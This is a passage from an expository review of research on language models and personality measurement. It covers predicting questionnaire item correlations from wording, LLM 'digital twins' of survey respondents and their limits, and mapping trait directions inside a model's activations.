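1. The model splits the first item into tokens and computes a list of numbers for each. These depend on the surrounding words, so "party" gets different numbers in "I am the life of the party" and "I always vote for the same party."
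2. It combines the tokens' lists, for example by averaging them, into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. It does the same for the second item.
4. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings serves as the predicted correlation.

The prediction for "I am the life of the party" and "I make friends easily" is 0.32, which is reasonable. For "I am the life of the party" and "I keep in the background," it is 0.35, but it should be negative because people who agree with one of these statements tend to disagree with the other.

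The mistake arises because embeddings also record what nearly all such sentences have in common. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first for being a short statement about oneself and the second for sociability. The party item might be (4, 1) and the background item (4, −1). To get the cosine similarity, we multiply the matching numbers, add the results, and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths (√17 each), which gives (16 − 1) ÷ 17 = 0.88. The items are opposites in sociability, the only number that matters here, but the similarity is still high because the 4 they share has a larger effect on the result.

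One remedy is to multiply the embedding of each reverse-worded item by −1, just as a researcher reverses the rating. The background item becomes (−4, 1), and its similarity to the party item falls to −0.88. But this also reverses the shared 4, so the item now looks like the opposite of every unreversed item, including those about tidiness. Yanitski and Westbury tried this on the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, and it didn't improve the match with the raw answers of 874,434 people.

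In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) instead subtract the average embedding of the whole questionnaire from each item's embedding. In the example, the average is (4, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. The method needs no list of reverse-worded items. However, they tested it mainly on a questionnaire about values, and they note that questionnaires with reverse-worded items need further work.

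Hommel and Arslan retrained their model to recognise contradictions, using about 570,000 sentence pairs that people had labelled as contradicting, implying or having no bearing on each other. They gave the contradictory pairs negative similarity targets. For example, "the moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day" originally had a similarity of 0.46, so their target became −0.46. This helped, but even after further training on questionnaire data, the model predicted positive correlations for 67% of item pairs, compared with 59% in people's answers.

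### Factors without respondents

Once a program has computed the similarity of every pair of items, researchers can run a factor analysis on the similarities as if they were correlations between people's answers. Yanitski and Westbury call this semantic factor analysis. Researchers can use it to check a new questionnaire before anyone fills it in.

They tried it on the same IPIP questionnaire with an embedding model that had no special training on personality data. Their criteria for the number of factors tied between five and six, so they kept five, following a rule that favours the smaller number. Three of the factors corresponded mainly to single Big Five traits. The other two mixed most of the extraversion items with five agreeableness items, perhaps because both traits involve warmth towards other people.

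The researchers then compared each factor with the closest one in the human answers, using congruence, a measure that equals 1 when two factors have the same pattern of loadings. Congruence ranged from 0.52 for agreeableness to 0.92 for openness. For individual pairs of items, similarity in meaning correlated at 0.46 with how similarly people answered them. Much of the Big Five can therefore be read from the wording, but this method couldn't have found all five traits if nobody had known what to look for.

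### Models trained on people's answers

Hommel and Arslan's predictions were much more accurate because they also trained their model, SurveyBot3000, on human data. In a second round of training, they gave it 74,339 pairs of questionnaire items, each with the correlation between people's answers to the two items. This round was meant to correct mistakes such as treating "I often feel blue" and "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" as related because both contain "often."

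The researchers then recorded the model's predictions for 246 items from many areas of psychology before collecting answers from several hundred Americans, 387 of whom were included in the main analysis. After adjustment for sampling error, the predicted correlations correlated with the human ones at 0.59 across 30,135 pairs of items and at 0.84 across pairs of scales. The general-purpose model they started from reached only 0.33 and 0.50. Scales are easier to predict because quirks in the wording of single items partly cancel out.

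Accuracy also varied with the subject of the items. It was 0.75 for pairs of items about work, where the semantic theory had done best, but only 0.34 for items about attitudes. The typical error for a pair of items was 0.17, so when the model predicts a correlation of 0.40, the human correlation could easily be 0.25 or 0.55.

An earlier test used items that SurveyBot3000 had not seen in training, covering personality and related differences between people. The general-purpose model reached 0.19 for items and 0.33 for scales, while SurveyBot3000 reached 0.67 and 0.87. SurveyBot3000 receives only the text of the items when it makes a prediction, so Hommel and Arslan write that its scale predictions rest on "nothing but semantic information contained in the items." But its training also taught it how answers to different items correlate across thousands of people. If it predicts that worriers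 sleep badly, it may have learned this from those people's answers rather than from the meaning of "worry."

The results of Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, show how much it matters whether a model has already seen the answers. They trained a similar model on 200,000 pairs of personality items:

| | Items seen in training | New items |
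|---|---|---|
| Match for pairs of items | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Match for pairs of scales | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Wulff and Mata avoided the problem of reverse-worded items by predicting only the strength of each correlation, not its sign. This probably helps explain why their result for new scales is lower than Hommel and Arslan's, which benefits from the signs.

SurveyBot3000 is also evidence against the claim that only psychological reasoning can reproduce trait structure. It never receives a person's answers, so it can't infer anything about an individual. Hommel and Arslan trained it on a single consumer graphics card. Its match of 0.84 for scales corresponds to an R² of 0.71, between the 0.52 that Liu and colleagues found for their wording baseline and the 0.88 or more for their language models. These figures come from different questionnaires, so we can't tell how much of the gap SurveyBot3000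 would close on Liu's task.

### Models without human correlations

Measuring how much wording contributes by itself requires models that haven't learned from people's answers to questionnaires. Pellert and colleagues applied general-purpose embedding models to a questionnaire that measures 19 values, such as conformity and self-direction, with three items each. After they subtracted the average embedding, the similarities between values explained 55% of the variation in the human data (a correlation of about 0.74). This is far better than the general-purpose model did in Hommel and Arslan's tests. But values may be an unusually easy case, because the theory behind the questionnaire arranges them in a circle of explicit opposites.

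Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts*, asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of questionnaire items directly, from −1 for opposites to 1 for identical meanings. They compared the ratings for eight psychological scales with published human correlations. The match was 0.41 when they averaged the ratings for each pair of scales and 0.73 when they took the median. Both methods are reasonable, so such a large difference on only eight scales is a reason not to rely on either number.

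An embedding model processes each item separately, so it might miss relations that are obvious when the items are side by side. Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, therefore tested 12 cross-encoders, models that read both items together. They used two personality questionnaires that 502 German speakers had answered, and they also ignored the signs of the correlations between items. Similarity of meaning explained up to 33% of the variation in the size of these correlations with the German items and up to 37% with English versions. The participants had answered in German, so the models must have picked up aspects of meaning that survive translation.

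The cross-encoder, which reads the items together, did not consistently outperform the ordinary embedding model. With one base model and English items, it explained 1% of the variation, compared with 49% for the embedding model. With another base model, it explained 29% and the embedding model 12%. The comparison used only 30 pairs of scales, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

General language models can also predict item correlations without special training. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did so more accurately than the vast majority of laypeople and of academic experts. If the correlations followed plainly from the meanings of the words, fluent speakers should have been hard to outperform. The models may have learned more about people from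 text than the words of an item convey, or they may be more consistent than a single human judge. They may also have seen some of the items and their published correlations in training, since many questionnaires are available online.

### What wording leaves out

We can tell from the meanings of "Today is Monday" and "Tomorrow is Tuesday" that the two answers should agree, but not what day it is. In the same way, we can't tell from a questionnaire's wording whether a particular person is anxious. *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, a later paper on the semantic theory, states explicitly that the theory predicts the relations between items, not people's scores.

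Wording also gives a single prediction for each pair of items, whoever answers them. If two traits are closely related among teenagers but not among pensioners, the same prediction can't be right for both.

Some relations between answers come from how bodies and lives work rather than from what words mean. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study in which Kojima and colleagues compared the wording of 145 Japanese items about psychiatric symptoms with people's answers. Both produced nearly the same general factor (congruence 0.97). But insomnia and physical symptoms formed a separate factor only in the answers, perhaps because they have common bodily causes. Symptoms can also cause each other. In an example from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a panic attack makes someone worry about having another, and the worry makes them avoid places where one might happen.

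A language model might still learn such relations. Books and web pages often mention that people who sleep badly get headaches, even though "insomnia" and "headache" mean different things. Embeddings therefore reflect both what words mean and how text describes people, and they don't separate the two cleanly.

### Whether language explains internal structure away

A sceptic could say that trait structure in a language model reflects only the language. *What are we really measuring?* argues similarly that the factors found in human questionnaires reflect associations between words as much as associations between psychological characteristics. If so, a model that reproduces the human correlations has partly reproduced facts about vocabulary.

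But the model may still have an internal trait structure that it learned from language, just as someone who has never visited Paris may know its layout from a guidebook. A model trained on text could hardly have learned about traits any other way. The lexical hypothesis also implies that language contains this information because speakers noticed how people differ and invented words for those differences.

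The objection is stronger against claims about what the structure represents. The directions for "anxious" and "nervous" would lie close together in any model that had learned English, so their closeness is poor evidence that the model has learned which traits go together in people. Researchers therefore need a control for wording, such as the synonym control in a study of 385 traits inside one model.

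A partial correlation estimates how much of the match between a model's internal trait geometry and the human pattern remains after controlling for question wording. The estimate can depend heavily on which wording-based prediction is used as the control. Suppose the geometry correlates at 0.70 with the human pattern, and the wording prediction correlates equally well with both. If the wording prediction correlates at 0.50 with each, as the general-purpose model's scale predictions did with the human pattern, the partial correlation is 0.60. If it correlates at 0.84, as SurveyBot3000's did, the partial correlation is close to zero.

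Neither control is ideal. The general-purpose model can't reliably tell opposites apart, so controlling for its output leaves in some structure that comes from wording. SurveyBot3000 was trained on people's answers, so controlling for its predictions also removes real knowledge about people. A better test would concentrate on relations such as that between insomnia and physical symptoms, where people's answers are correlated even though the questions differ in meaning.

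## How the amount of personal information changes the recovered network

The wording of a questionnaire can't distinguish one respondent from another, so a model needs facts about a particular person to answer as that person. Zhang and Ma tested how many facts it needs and of what kind. In the reverse of Liu's twenty-answer experiment, they gave models other information about each person and had them fill in a Big Five questionnaire.

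### Two surveys and seven kinds of input

Study 3 of their paper uses two existing surveys of Americans. Study 3a uses Twin-2K-500, whose 2,058 participants answered more than 500 questions over four waves. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), these include 14 questions on demographics, 279 from personality tests, and others on cognitive ability, economic preferences and decision-making. The models had to reproduce each person's answers to the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Study 3b uses 702 participants from COVID-Dynamic, which followed people through the pandemic from April 2020 to January 2021, and a different Big Five questionnaire with 60 items.

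Zhang and Ma made digital twins with four models: Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus. In Study 3a, some twins received only a person's demographics, such as age, education, religion and income. Others received only the person's answers to 17 decision tasks, most of them classic tests of biases in judgment. Others received the full record, which contained both, plus every psychological scale except the Big Five. To create the inputs in between, Zhang and Ma sorted the scales by how strongly they correlate with the Big Five in people.

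Three measures compare the twins with the people:

- The item-level correlation takes one item at a time. It is high if the people who agree most with the item have the twins who agree most with it.
- The profile correlation takes one person at a time. It is high if the twin agrees most with the same items as the person does.
- Network similarity is a form of structural alignment. It compares the 105 correlations between people's five trait scores and 21 other scale scores with the same 105 correlations calculated from the twins' trait scores.

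The table gives the range across the four models in Study 3a.

| Information in the prompt | Item-level correlation | Profile correlation | Network similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks only | 0.05–0.06 | 0.44–0.51 | 0.23–0.30 |
| Demographics only | 0.09–0.13 | 0.45–0.51 | 0.55–0.72 |
| Demographics and tasks | 0.08–0.12 | 0.46–0.51 | 0.49–0.69 |
| The same, plus scales correlating below 0.3 with the Big Five | 0.14–0.21 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.59–0.77 |
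| The same, plus scales correlating below 0.5 | 0.24–0.34 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.79–0.90 |
| The same, plus scales correlating above 0.5 | 0.40–0.48 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Full record | 0.38–0.49 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.96–0.98 |

The relevance of the information mattered more than the amount. Adding the decision tasks to the demographics lowered network similarity for all four models. The few scales most closely related to the Big Five worked about as well as the full record, and gpt-oss did slightly better with them alone. In Study 3b, the full record again gave the best predictions, and people's written memories of the pandemic gave the worst. Telling the models the date of the survey or what was happening in the pandemic made no clear difference.

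Seven of the 21 scale scores correlate at more than 0.5, in either direction, with at least one Big Five trait. They include depression, enjoyment of thinking, and a separate measure of conscientiousness. None of the seven is strongly related to extraversion, which the twins recovered worst. With the full record, the twins' extraversion scores correlated at 0.31 to 0.55 with people's real scores, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for conscientiousness. But the separate conscientiousness scale correlates at 0.72 with the Big Five version, so copying a person's score from it would have worked almost as well.

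### How a good network can hide poor predictions

Liu's models matched the human pattern well but predicted individuals poorly. This is possible because a correlation matrix doesn't record which person gave which answer. The invented scores below show an extreme case.

| Person | Real neuroticism | Real stress | Simulated neuroticism | Simulated stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
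| Ben | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Cleo | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Dan | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Neuroticism and stress correlate at 0.60 in both the real and the simulated scores. But the model assigned Ana's scores to Cleo, Cleo's to Dan, Dan's to Ben and Ben's to Ana, and the correlation between simulated and real scores is exactly zero for both traits.

Zhang and Ma's network is harder to match than this because they correlated the twins' simulated traits with people's real scores on the other scales, so shuffling the twins among people would destroy the match. In the full-record condition, however, the prompt contained those same scales, which makes the match easier. For example, neuroticism and depression correlate at 0.62 in the human data. A program could create a "neuroticism" score with the same correlation by adding the right amount of random noise to each person's depression score. That entry in the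 network would match the human data perfectly, but the invented score would correlate with real neuroticism at only about 0.38 (0.62 × 0.62), which corresponds to 15% of the variation between people.

The real twins predicted neuroticism much better than that, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.74 for the full record. They also relied heavily on the depression scores. When the prompt contained the most relevant scales, simulated neuroticism correlated with depression at 0.79 to 0.84 instead of 0.62. The shared-input account predicts this exaggeration.

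Network similarity also ignores the size of the correlations. Twins given only demographics reached a similarity of up to 0.72, but their correlations differed from the human ones by 0.16 to 0.19 on average. A table of zeros would differ by 0.21, so these twins had recovered very little. With the full record, the average difference was about 0.05.

Some of the relations the models inferred from demographics look like stereotypes. One of the 21 scores, vertical collectivism, measures how much someone puts duty to family or group first. In people, this score is almost uncorrelated with openness (−0.04). In the demographics-only twins of all four models, the correlation was between −0.27 and −0.29. The models presumably guessed low openness from facts such as religion or politics, which do predict collectivism. The false relation disappeared once the prompt included the most relevant scales.

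### Why profile correlations and accuracy look better

The profile correlations in the table start at about 0.45, even where the item-level correlations are close to zero. A model can reach profile correlations this high by giving everyone an average person's answers, because most people agree more with some statements than with others.

Suppose people's average answers to five items are 4.5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.5, and a model gives these averages for everyone. One person answered 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another answered 4, 5, 2, 3 and 1. The model's profile correlations are 0.99 and 0.81, although it used no information about either person. It gives both people the same answer to any single item, so its answers don't show which of them agreed more with that item.

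The conscientiousness items show the same effect in Study 3a. When the models saw only the decision tasks, their profile correlations for these items were between 0.85 and 0.88, but their item-level correlations were about 0.05. For extraversion, the profile correlations were near zero, probably because people's average answers differ less from one extraversion item to the next, which leaves the models less of an average pattern to copy.

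Accuracy scores that give partial credit for near misses are also hard to interpret. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 0.748 for twins with a detailed record of the person and 0.746 for twins with only demographics. Random answers scored 0.629. The detailed record added almost nothing beyond demographics, but a reader could not tell this from the 0.748 alone.

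### Whether the items group together in the same way

Zhang and Ma also tested whether a Big Five questionnaire has the same internal structure in people and in twins. They represented each item as a point and connected two items if their answers remained correlated after accounting for all the other items. An algorithm then divided the items into densely connected clusters, called communities. The researchers repeated this on resampled data and removed items that kept changing community.

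Configural invariance requires these communities to match in people and twins. The researchers called invariance partial if it held only after they removed some items or if one trait split into two communities. If they had to remove more than half of a trait's items, they counted the test as failed. Every twin here has a human counterpart, whereas tests of models that answer as invented people can only compare two populations.

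Four models and seven inputs gave 28 comparisons in Study 3a. Fifteen reached full configural invariance, 12 were partial, and one failed. Gemma reached full invariance with all seven inputs, gpt-oss with four, DeepSeek with three and Qwen with one. Several of the partial results required removing an openness item about preferring routine work.

More personal information did not reliably produce cleaner communities. Gemma passed with only demographics or only decision tasks as input. Gpt-oss did too, but it reached only partial invariance with some richer inputs. So a model can produce answers with a Big Five structure from little information about individuals if it can group related statements, and much of that grouping can be inferred from the wording. The test pooled human and simulated answers, which may have helped the twins pass. But when Zhang and Ma compared each model's twins across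 inputs, without human data, the five communities mostly remained.

Metric invariance also requires the loadings to match. In this method, an item's loading is the total strength of its connections to the other items in its community. The researchers shuffled the labels "human" and "twin" many times to see how large a difference in loadings could arise by chance.

No comparison between people and twins in Study 3a reached metric invariance. More than half the items had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger in the twins. In DeepSeek's full-record twins, for example, the loading was 0.19 higher than in people for an item about being full of energy and 0.26 lower for one about staying relaxed under stress. The same neuroticism score may therefore come from items that fit together differently in twins than in people. Some differences were significant despite being small,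 though, because samples of this size can detect a difference as small as 0.05.

In Study 3b, every comparison reached partial metric invariance, and fewer than half the items differed. This might mean the twins matched people more closely, but Study 3b had only about a third as many participants, so its test was less likely to detect small differences. The human answers didn't separate cleanly into five communities either. Configural invariance failed for gpt-oss with the full record and was partial in every other comparison.

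These results limit how researchers can use simulated scores. A similar network of correlations does not show that the questionnaire measures the same thing in people and their simulated twins. Zhang and Ma warn that if a researcher enters the twins' openness scores into a regression with other variables, the result may partly reflect how the model organises the items rather than how openness works in people.

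### Compressed answers and what calibration repairs

Twins also differ from each other less than people do. The decision tasks in Zhang and Ma's Study 2, which used the same participants and six models, give extreme examples. In one guessing game, every model always chose the option most likely to win, but only 30% of people did. When Qwen 2.5 Max estimated the number of countries in Africa, it gave the correct answer, 54, for 99.95% of its twins. In a well-known scenario about the risks of a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, while five of the six models refused it in fewer than 10% of cases.

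Zhang and Ma also found that the twins tend to answer too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. Any imperfect prediction has this tendency, so it doesn't prove compression on its own. If the twins' answers varied as much as people's and correlated with them at 0.48, a person one point above average would still have a twin only 0.48 points above average.

To see whether a sample of real answers could correct the full-record twins, the researchers used 10%, 25% or 50% of the participants to estimate the twins' errors, then applied the correction to everyone else. The simplest correction subtracts the average error for each item. A more flexible version also uses the twin's original answer. The table shows both for DeepSeek's extraversion scores, with errors estimated from 25% of the participants. The last column shows the average distance the twins'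 scores would have to move to match the distribution of people's scores.

| Correction | Average score (people: 2.87) | Average error per person | Mismatch between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Average error for each item | 2.87 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| The same, plus the twin's original answer | 2.87 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

Both corrections fixed the average, but the one that predicted individuals best made the distribution less realistic. It reduced the error by pulling uncertain predictions towards the middle, which compressed the scores even further. But when the researchers forced the twins' answers to have the same distribution as people's, the item-level correlations fell for every model.

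Neither correction in the table helped the models tell people apart. Gemma's item-level correlation stayed at 0.485 with both, because shifting or rescaling all the answers to an item doesn't change which twins agree with it most. The profile correlations improved, from 0.605 to 0.658 for Gemma with the more flexible correction, because calibration supplies the average answer to each item and profile correlations rise when predictions match those averages.

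Calibration also brought the correlations between the Big Five and other scales closer to the human ones, most reliably when the researchers used 25% or 50% of the participants. But 25% of this sample is about 500 people, whose answers alone would typically give each correlation to within 0.04. That is slightly more accurate than the uncorrected twins, so the twins are useful only if combining them with the human sample gives better estimates than the sample alone.

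### Interviews, posts and life stories

*Synthetic Personalities* summarises results for twins built from interviews rather than questionnaire answers alone. It reports accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, these twins scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for demographics alone. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised the score to 0.86. The interview-based twins scored 0.80 on a Big Five questionnaire but only 0.66 on economic games, so a description that predicts attitudes well may be much less useful for predicting choices.

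Social media posts have worked less well. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each author. They also ran the models without any posts. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 points on the five-point scale with the posts, while Gemma and Llama had an error of 0.47 without them, so a low average error isn't evidence that a model learned anything about the author.

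Di Cursi and colleagues then separated people with low, middle and high scores. GPT-4's error for openness was about 0.2 for the highest quarter and 0.4 for the middle half, but 1.1 for the lowest quarter. Most people in the sample scored high on openness, so a model could do well on average by assuming that everyone did. Longer samples of a person's writing didn't consistently reduce the error. All four models are now old, and newer ones might find more in the same posts.

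In another condition, the researchers gave the models each person's actual Big Five scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 gave the questionnaire answers that best matched these scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Because GPT-4 could express a trait once it had the score, its difficulty with posts seems to have come partly from inferring traits from them. This condition can't show whether a model can predict someone's personality, because the prompt already contains those scores.

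The same caution applies to a more elaborate experiment by Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*. They started with the real questionnaire answers of 290 people, covering the six HEXACO traits and nine other scores:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers into a description of about 1,000 words. It also had some biographical facts and a note on the person's appearance.
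2. GPT-4.1 used the description to answer a 24-part life-story interview in the first person.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the resulting story and filled in the HEXACO questionnaire for its narrator.

The recovered trait scores correlated with the people's original ones at 0.75 on average, from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. When people take a longer version of the questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, their two sets of scores typically correlate at about 0.89. With other models, the averages were between 0.72 and 0.75 for nine combinations of writer and scorer. The stories didn't simply repeat the questionnaire, since a search of about 2.3 million words found no near-copies of its items.

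But the original input contained all 60 questionnaire answers, so the 0.75 measures how much information survives two rewritings. Zhang and Ma's twins had to infer answers that were not in their input. When Sonnet scored the descriptions without the stories, the correlation was 0.88, so writing the stories lost some of the information.

Wigler and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing the stories with recordings of the same people in conversation. They had models rate both for ten qualities, such as warmth, vulnerability and humour. Nine of the ten correlated significantly, but only at 0.13 to 0.27. Three-minute conversations are a noisy measure of anyone, which must partly explain the low correlations. Even so, the stories are a much weaker guide to how people talk than to their questionnaire scores, which models can recover fairly well.

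Zhang and Ma found a similar limit when their twins wrote about memories of the pandemic. A fuller record brought the content closer to what people wrote on themes such as threat and social ties, but it didn't make the style more human. People mentioned more specific names, places and dates than any model's twins did, however much information the prompt contained.

### Groups and individuals

The evidence best supports using twins to explore how traits are related across a group, provided that the prompt includes scales closely related to those traits. A psychologist could use them to find relations worth testing before recruiting participants. Treating the simulated relations as findings would be risky, because the models sometimes produce false ones, as they did for openness and collectivism.

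Group-level results are also less dependable outside questionnaires. In Study 2, Zhang and Ma tested whether twins reproduced 16 known effects in human judgment, such as continuing with a bad investment because of money already spent. The six models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) adds that even when results match for a whole population, relations within subgroups or a study's conclusions may not.

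The support is much weaker for individuals. Even with the full record, the item-level correlations were below 0.5, and they were lowest for extraversion, which had no closely related scale in the prompt. An employer or clinician who used a twin's answers in place of a person's own would often be wrong about that person, especially if the person's scores were unusual.

Poor individual predictions also limit how far twins can reduce the number of people a study needs. Twins whose answers correlate with people's at ρ can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most a fraction ρ², according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). In the experiments from Twin-2K-500, most correlations were so low that the reduction was below 1%, even where the twins reproduced the average effect. The largest reduction was 6.7%, which makes 1,000 human participants as informative as 1,072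 without twins.

By the same formula, a correlation of 0.75, close to those for the best-predicted traits in Study 3a, would make 1,000 participants as informative as about 2,300. But a simple regression on the same scales might predict the traits just as well. Zhang and Ma compared their twins with random answers, not with a regression, so we can't tell how much of this benefit requires a language model.

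## A map of 385 traits inside one model

Geng and colleagues mapped 385 traits in the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct to find out whether a model also represents the human trait pattern internally. Two earlier studies had looked for the main dimensions of personality in how language models handle trait adjectives.

### Dimensions from adjectives

Following the lexical hypothesis, psychologists have long asked people to rate themselves and others on lists of adjectives. The lists have to be short because nobody will rate thousands of adjectives. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, replaced the respondents with DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that learned language by filling in missing words. For each of 435 adjectives, they gave the model a sentence that began "Those close to me say I have a" and continued with two blanks and the adjective. To fill the blanks, the model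 has to predict words that would suit such a person. They averaged the numbers it computed for the two blanks and correlated the results for every pair of adjectives.

They compared this pattern with 899 sets of human ratings of the same adjectives. The first three dimensions roughly matched agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, with congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly, and the fourth and fifth dimensions changed with the wording of the sentence. These numbers mainly capture what single adjectives mean, as embeddings of questionnaire items do, even though they come from inside a model.

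*Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* used outputs instead. The researchers showed models 208 short personal stories, asked for one adjective to describe each story's author, and recorded the probability of each of 100 adjectives. Some adjectives are rare whatever the story (the least likely was "unenvious"), so the researchers subtracted each adjective's average. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the dimension along which the stories differ most, then the one that explains most of the remaining variation, and so on. With Llama 3.1 70B, the first five dimensions explained 74.3% of the variation, and the sixth explained much less than the fifth.

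The researchers matched these five dimensions to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness, in that order. But GPT-4 had written the stories from instructions that set each of the Big Five to high or low, and the adjectives were a standard list with 20 markers for each trait, so five dimensions were built into both the stories and the vocabulary. The result shows that a model can recover the five settings from a story, but not that it would have arrived at five dimensions with other material. When each dimension predicts one trait, accuracy is between 73% and 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. The match is also imperfect, because the adjectives with the highest values on the "openness" dimension include "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn", none of which is a marker of openness.

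### The human side of the map

Geng and colleagues took their human data from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters. Someone who knows Harry Potter might rate Hermione Granger from 1 to 100 on a scale between "cowardly" and "brave". The quiz has collected about 77 million ratings. The researchers used the ratings for 2,000 characters on 414 trait scales, after excluding scales such as age, looks and occupation.

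The researchers averaged the ratings for each character on each scale, typically from 26 people, and correlated the scales across characters. They then divided the quiz sessions at random into two halves and built a correlation matrix from each. The two matrices correlated at 0.998, so noise in the ratings can't explain much of any mismatch with the model.

This matrix records people's impressions of invented characters, whereas the questionnaire studies used real people's answers about themselves. According to the systematic distortion hypothesis, such impressions partly reflect raters' ideas about which traits belong together. Here the researchers wanted to measure those shared ideas. A model that matches them has learned how people think traits go together, which may differ from how they actually do.

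### The model's side

To find the direction for a trait, the researchers followed these steps:

1. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote ten situations in which people at the two ends of the scale would act differently. The situations didn't name the trait.
2. Qwen responded to each situation in the role of a character. The researchers used the five characters with the highest human ratings on the scale and the five with the lowest, and they included the trait in the prompt: "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning."
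3. Qwen wrote three replies for each combination, or 150 for each end of the scale.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those that strongly expressed the intended end.
5. They calculated the trait direction from the activations at layer 20 for the remaining replies.

Enough usable replies remained for 385 traits. Four people also judged 100 of the replies without knowing which end of a trait Qwen had been asked to express. Among the replies the filter kept, they saw the intended end in 79%, couldn't tell in 15%, and saw the opposite end in 6%. Such mistakes probably blur the directions, which would make a match with the human data harder to find.

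### How well the two sides match

Across the 73,920 pairs of traits, the Mantel correlation between the model's trait geometry and the human matrix was 0.765. None of 10,000 random shuffles of the traits produced a correlation close to that.

As with structural alignment, matching just the signs of the human correlations can produce much of this figure. If those correlations followed a bell curve around zero, a table recording only whether each was positive or negative would still correlate with them at about 0.80. Getting nearly all the signs right would be impressive, but the model might do that without distinguishing strong relations from moderate ones.

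To control for near-synonyms, Geng and colleagues linked scales whose correlation in humans was at least 0.8 in either direction. They grouped scales connected by these links, directly or through other scales, and removed every pair within a group. The Mantel correlation fell only to 0.708.

This control is very strict in one respect. It removed 15,297 pairs, about a fifth of the total, so at least one group must have contained more than 80 scales. A group that large must include many traits that aren't synonyms. But the control groups scales by human correlations and ignores their wording, so two scales with related meanings stay in the comparison if no chain of strong correlations connects them. Controlling for similarities from an embedding model would test more directly how much the wording explains.

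The match also varies by trait. For each trait, the researchers took its relations to all the other traits in the model and correlated them with the same relations in the human data. The median correlation was 0.80. Traits that show clearly in behaviour matched best, such as "empath" versus "psychopath" at 0.92. "Coke" versus "Pepsi" at 0.10 and "activist" versus "nonpartisan" at −0.14 were among the worst. It's hard to see how a reply to an everyday situation could express a trait like "Coke" versus "Pepsi", so we can infer little about the model's grasp of personality from failures like these.

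### Whether the characters carried the structure

The method's most serious problem is its use of named characters. If people rate Petyr Baelish as both highly cunning and highly manipulative, he helps define both directions. The two directions will then share whatever is distinctive about his replies, including his vocabulary and his interest in court politics. This may make them look similar even if the model doesn't connect cunning with manipulation.

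Each of the 385 traits needs ten characters, but the researchers used only 877 different characters, so each one appears under more than four traits on average. They chose the characters using the same human ratings that they used for the human matrix. Traits that correlate strongly in those ratings will therefore tend to share characters, which can bring some of the human pattern into the model's directions.

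Geng and colleagues tested this by extracting the directions in three ways, on the 220 traits where all three worked.

| What the prompt contained | Mantel correlation |
|---|---|
| Trait only | 0.635 |
| Character only | 0.707 |
| Character and trait | 0.775 |

Without any characters, the match was weaker but still substantial, with shared variation falling from about 60% to 40%. Characters may have raised the figure by bringing in the human pattern, or they may only have helped the model express the traits more vividly. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so 0.635, the figure without characters, is the safer estimate of what the model contributes.

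With the trait-only prompts, the model's activations during a reply may partly reflect the meaning of the word "cunning" rather than cunning behaviour, because the prompt is still in the model's context. The character-only prompts don't contain that word. The match persists when either the trait word or the character is missing, so neither can be its only source, although each might inflate the result in its own condition.

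The 220 traits are also a selected group. When the prompt named only the trait, Qwen often wouldn't act out the harmful end of a scale, and 18 of 54 morally loaded scales had too few usable replies at that end. The comparison without characters is therefore less informative about traits such as cruelty, on which people's impressions of characters differ sharply.

As another check, Geng and colleagues computed a separate direction from each pair of characters, one from each end of the scale. Directions for the same trait had a median similarity of 0.595, so they didn't just reflect individual characters. The researchers compare this with a median of 0.003 for directions from different traits, but that baseline is weak because the order of the two ends is arbitrary, so positive and negative similarities cancel out even if many are large.

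### Reading characters from their dialogue

If the directions represent traits, they should also work on text that the model didn't write. Geng and colleagues collected quoted lines from 256 fictional characters who had not been used to define the directions. Each character had at least 300 words of dialogue, containing almost no trait words. They ran the lines through Qwen, averaged its activations for each character, and measured how closely the average aligned with each of the 385 directions. They then correlated the resulting profile with human ratings of that character.

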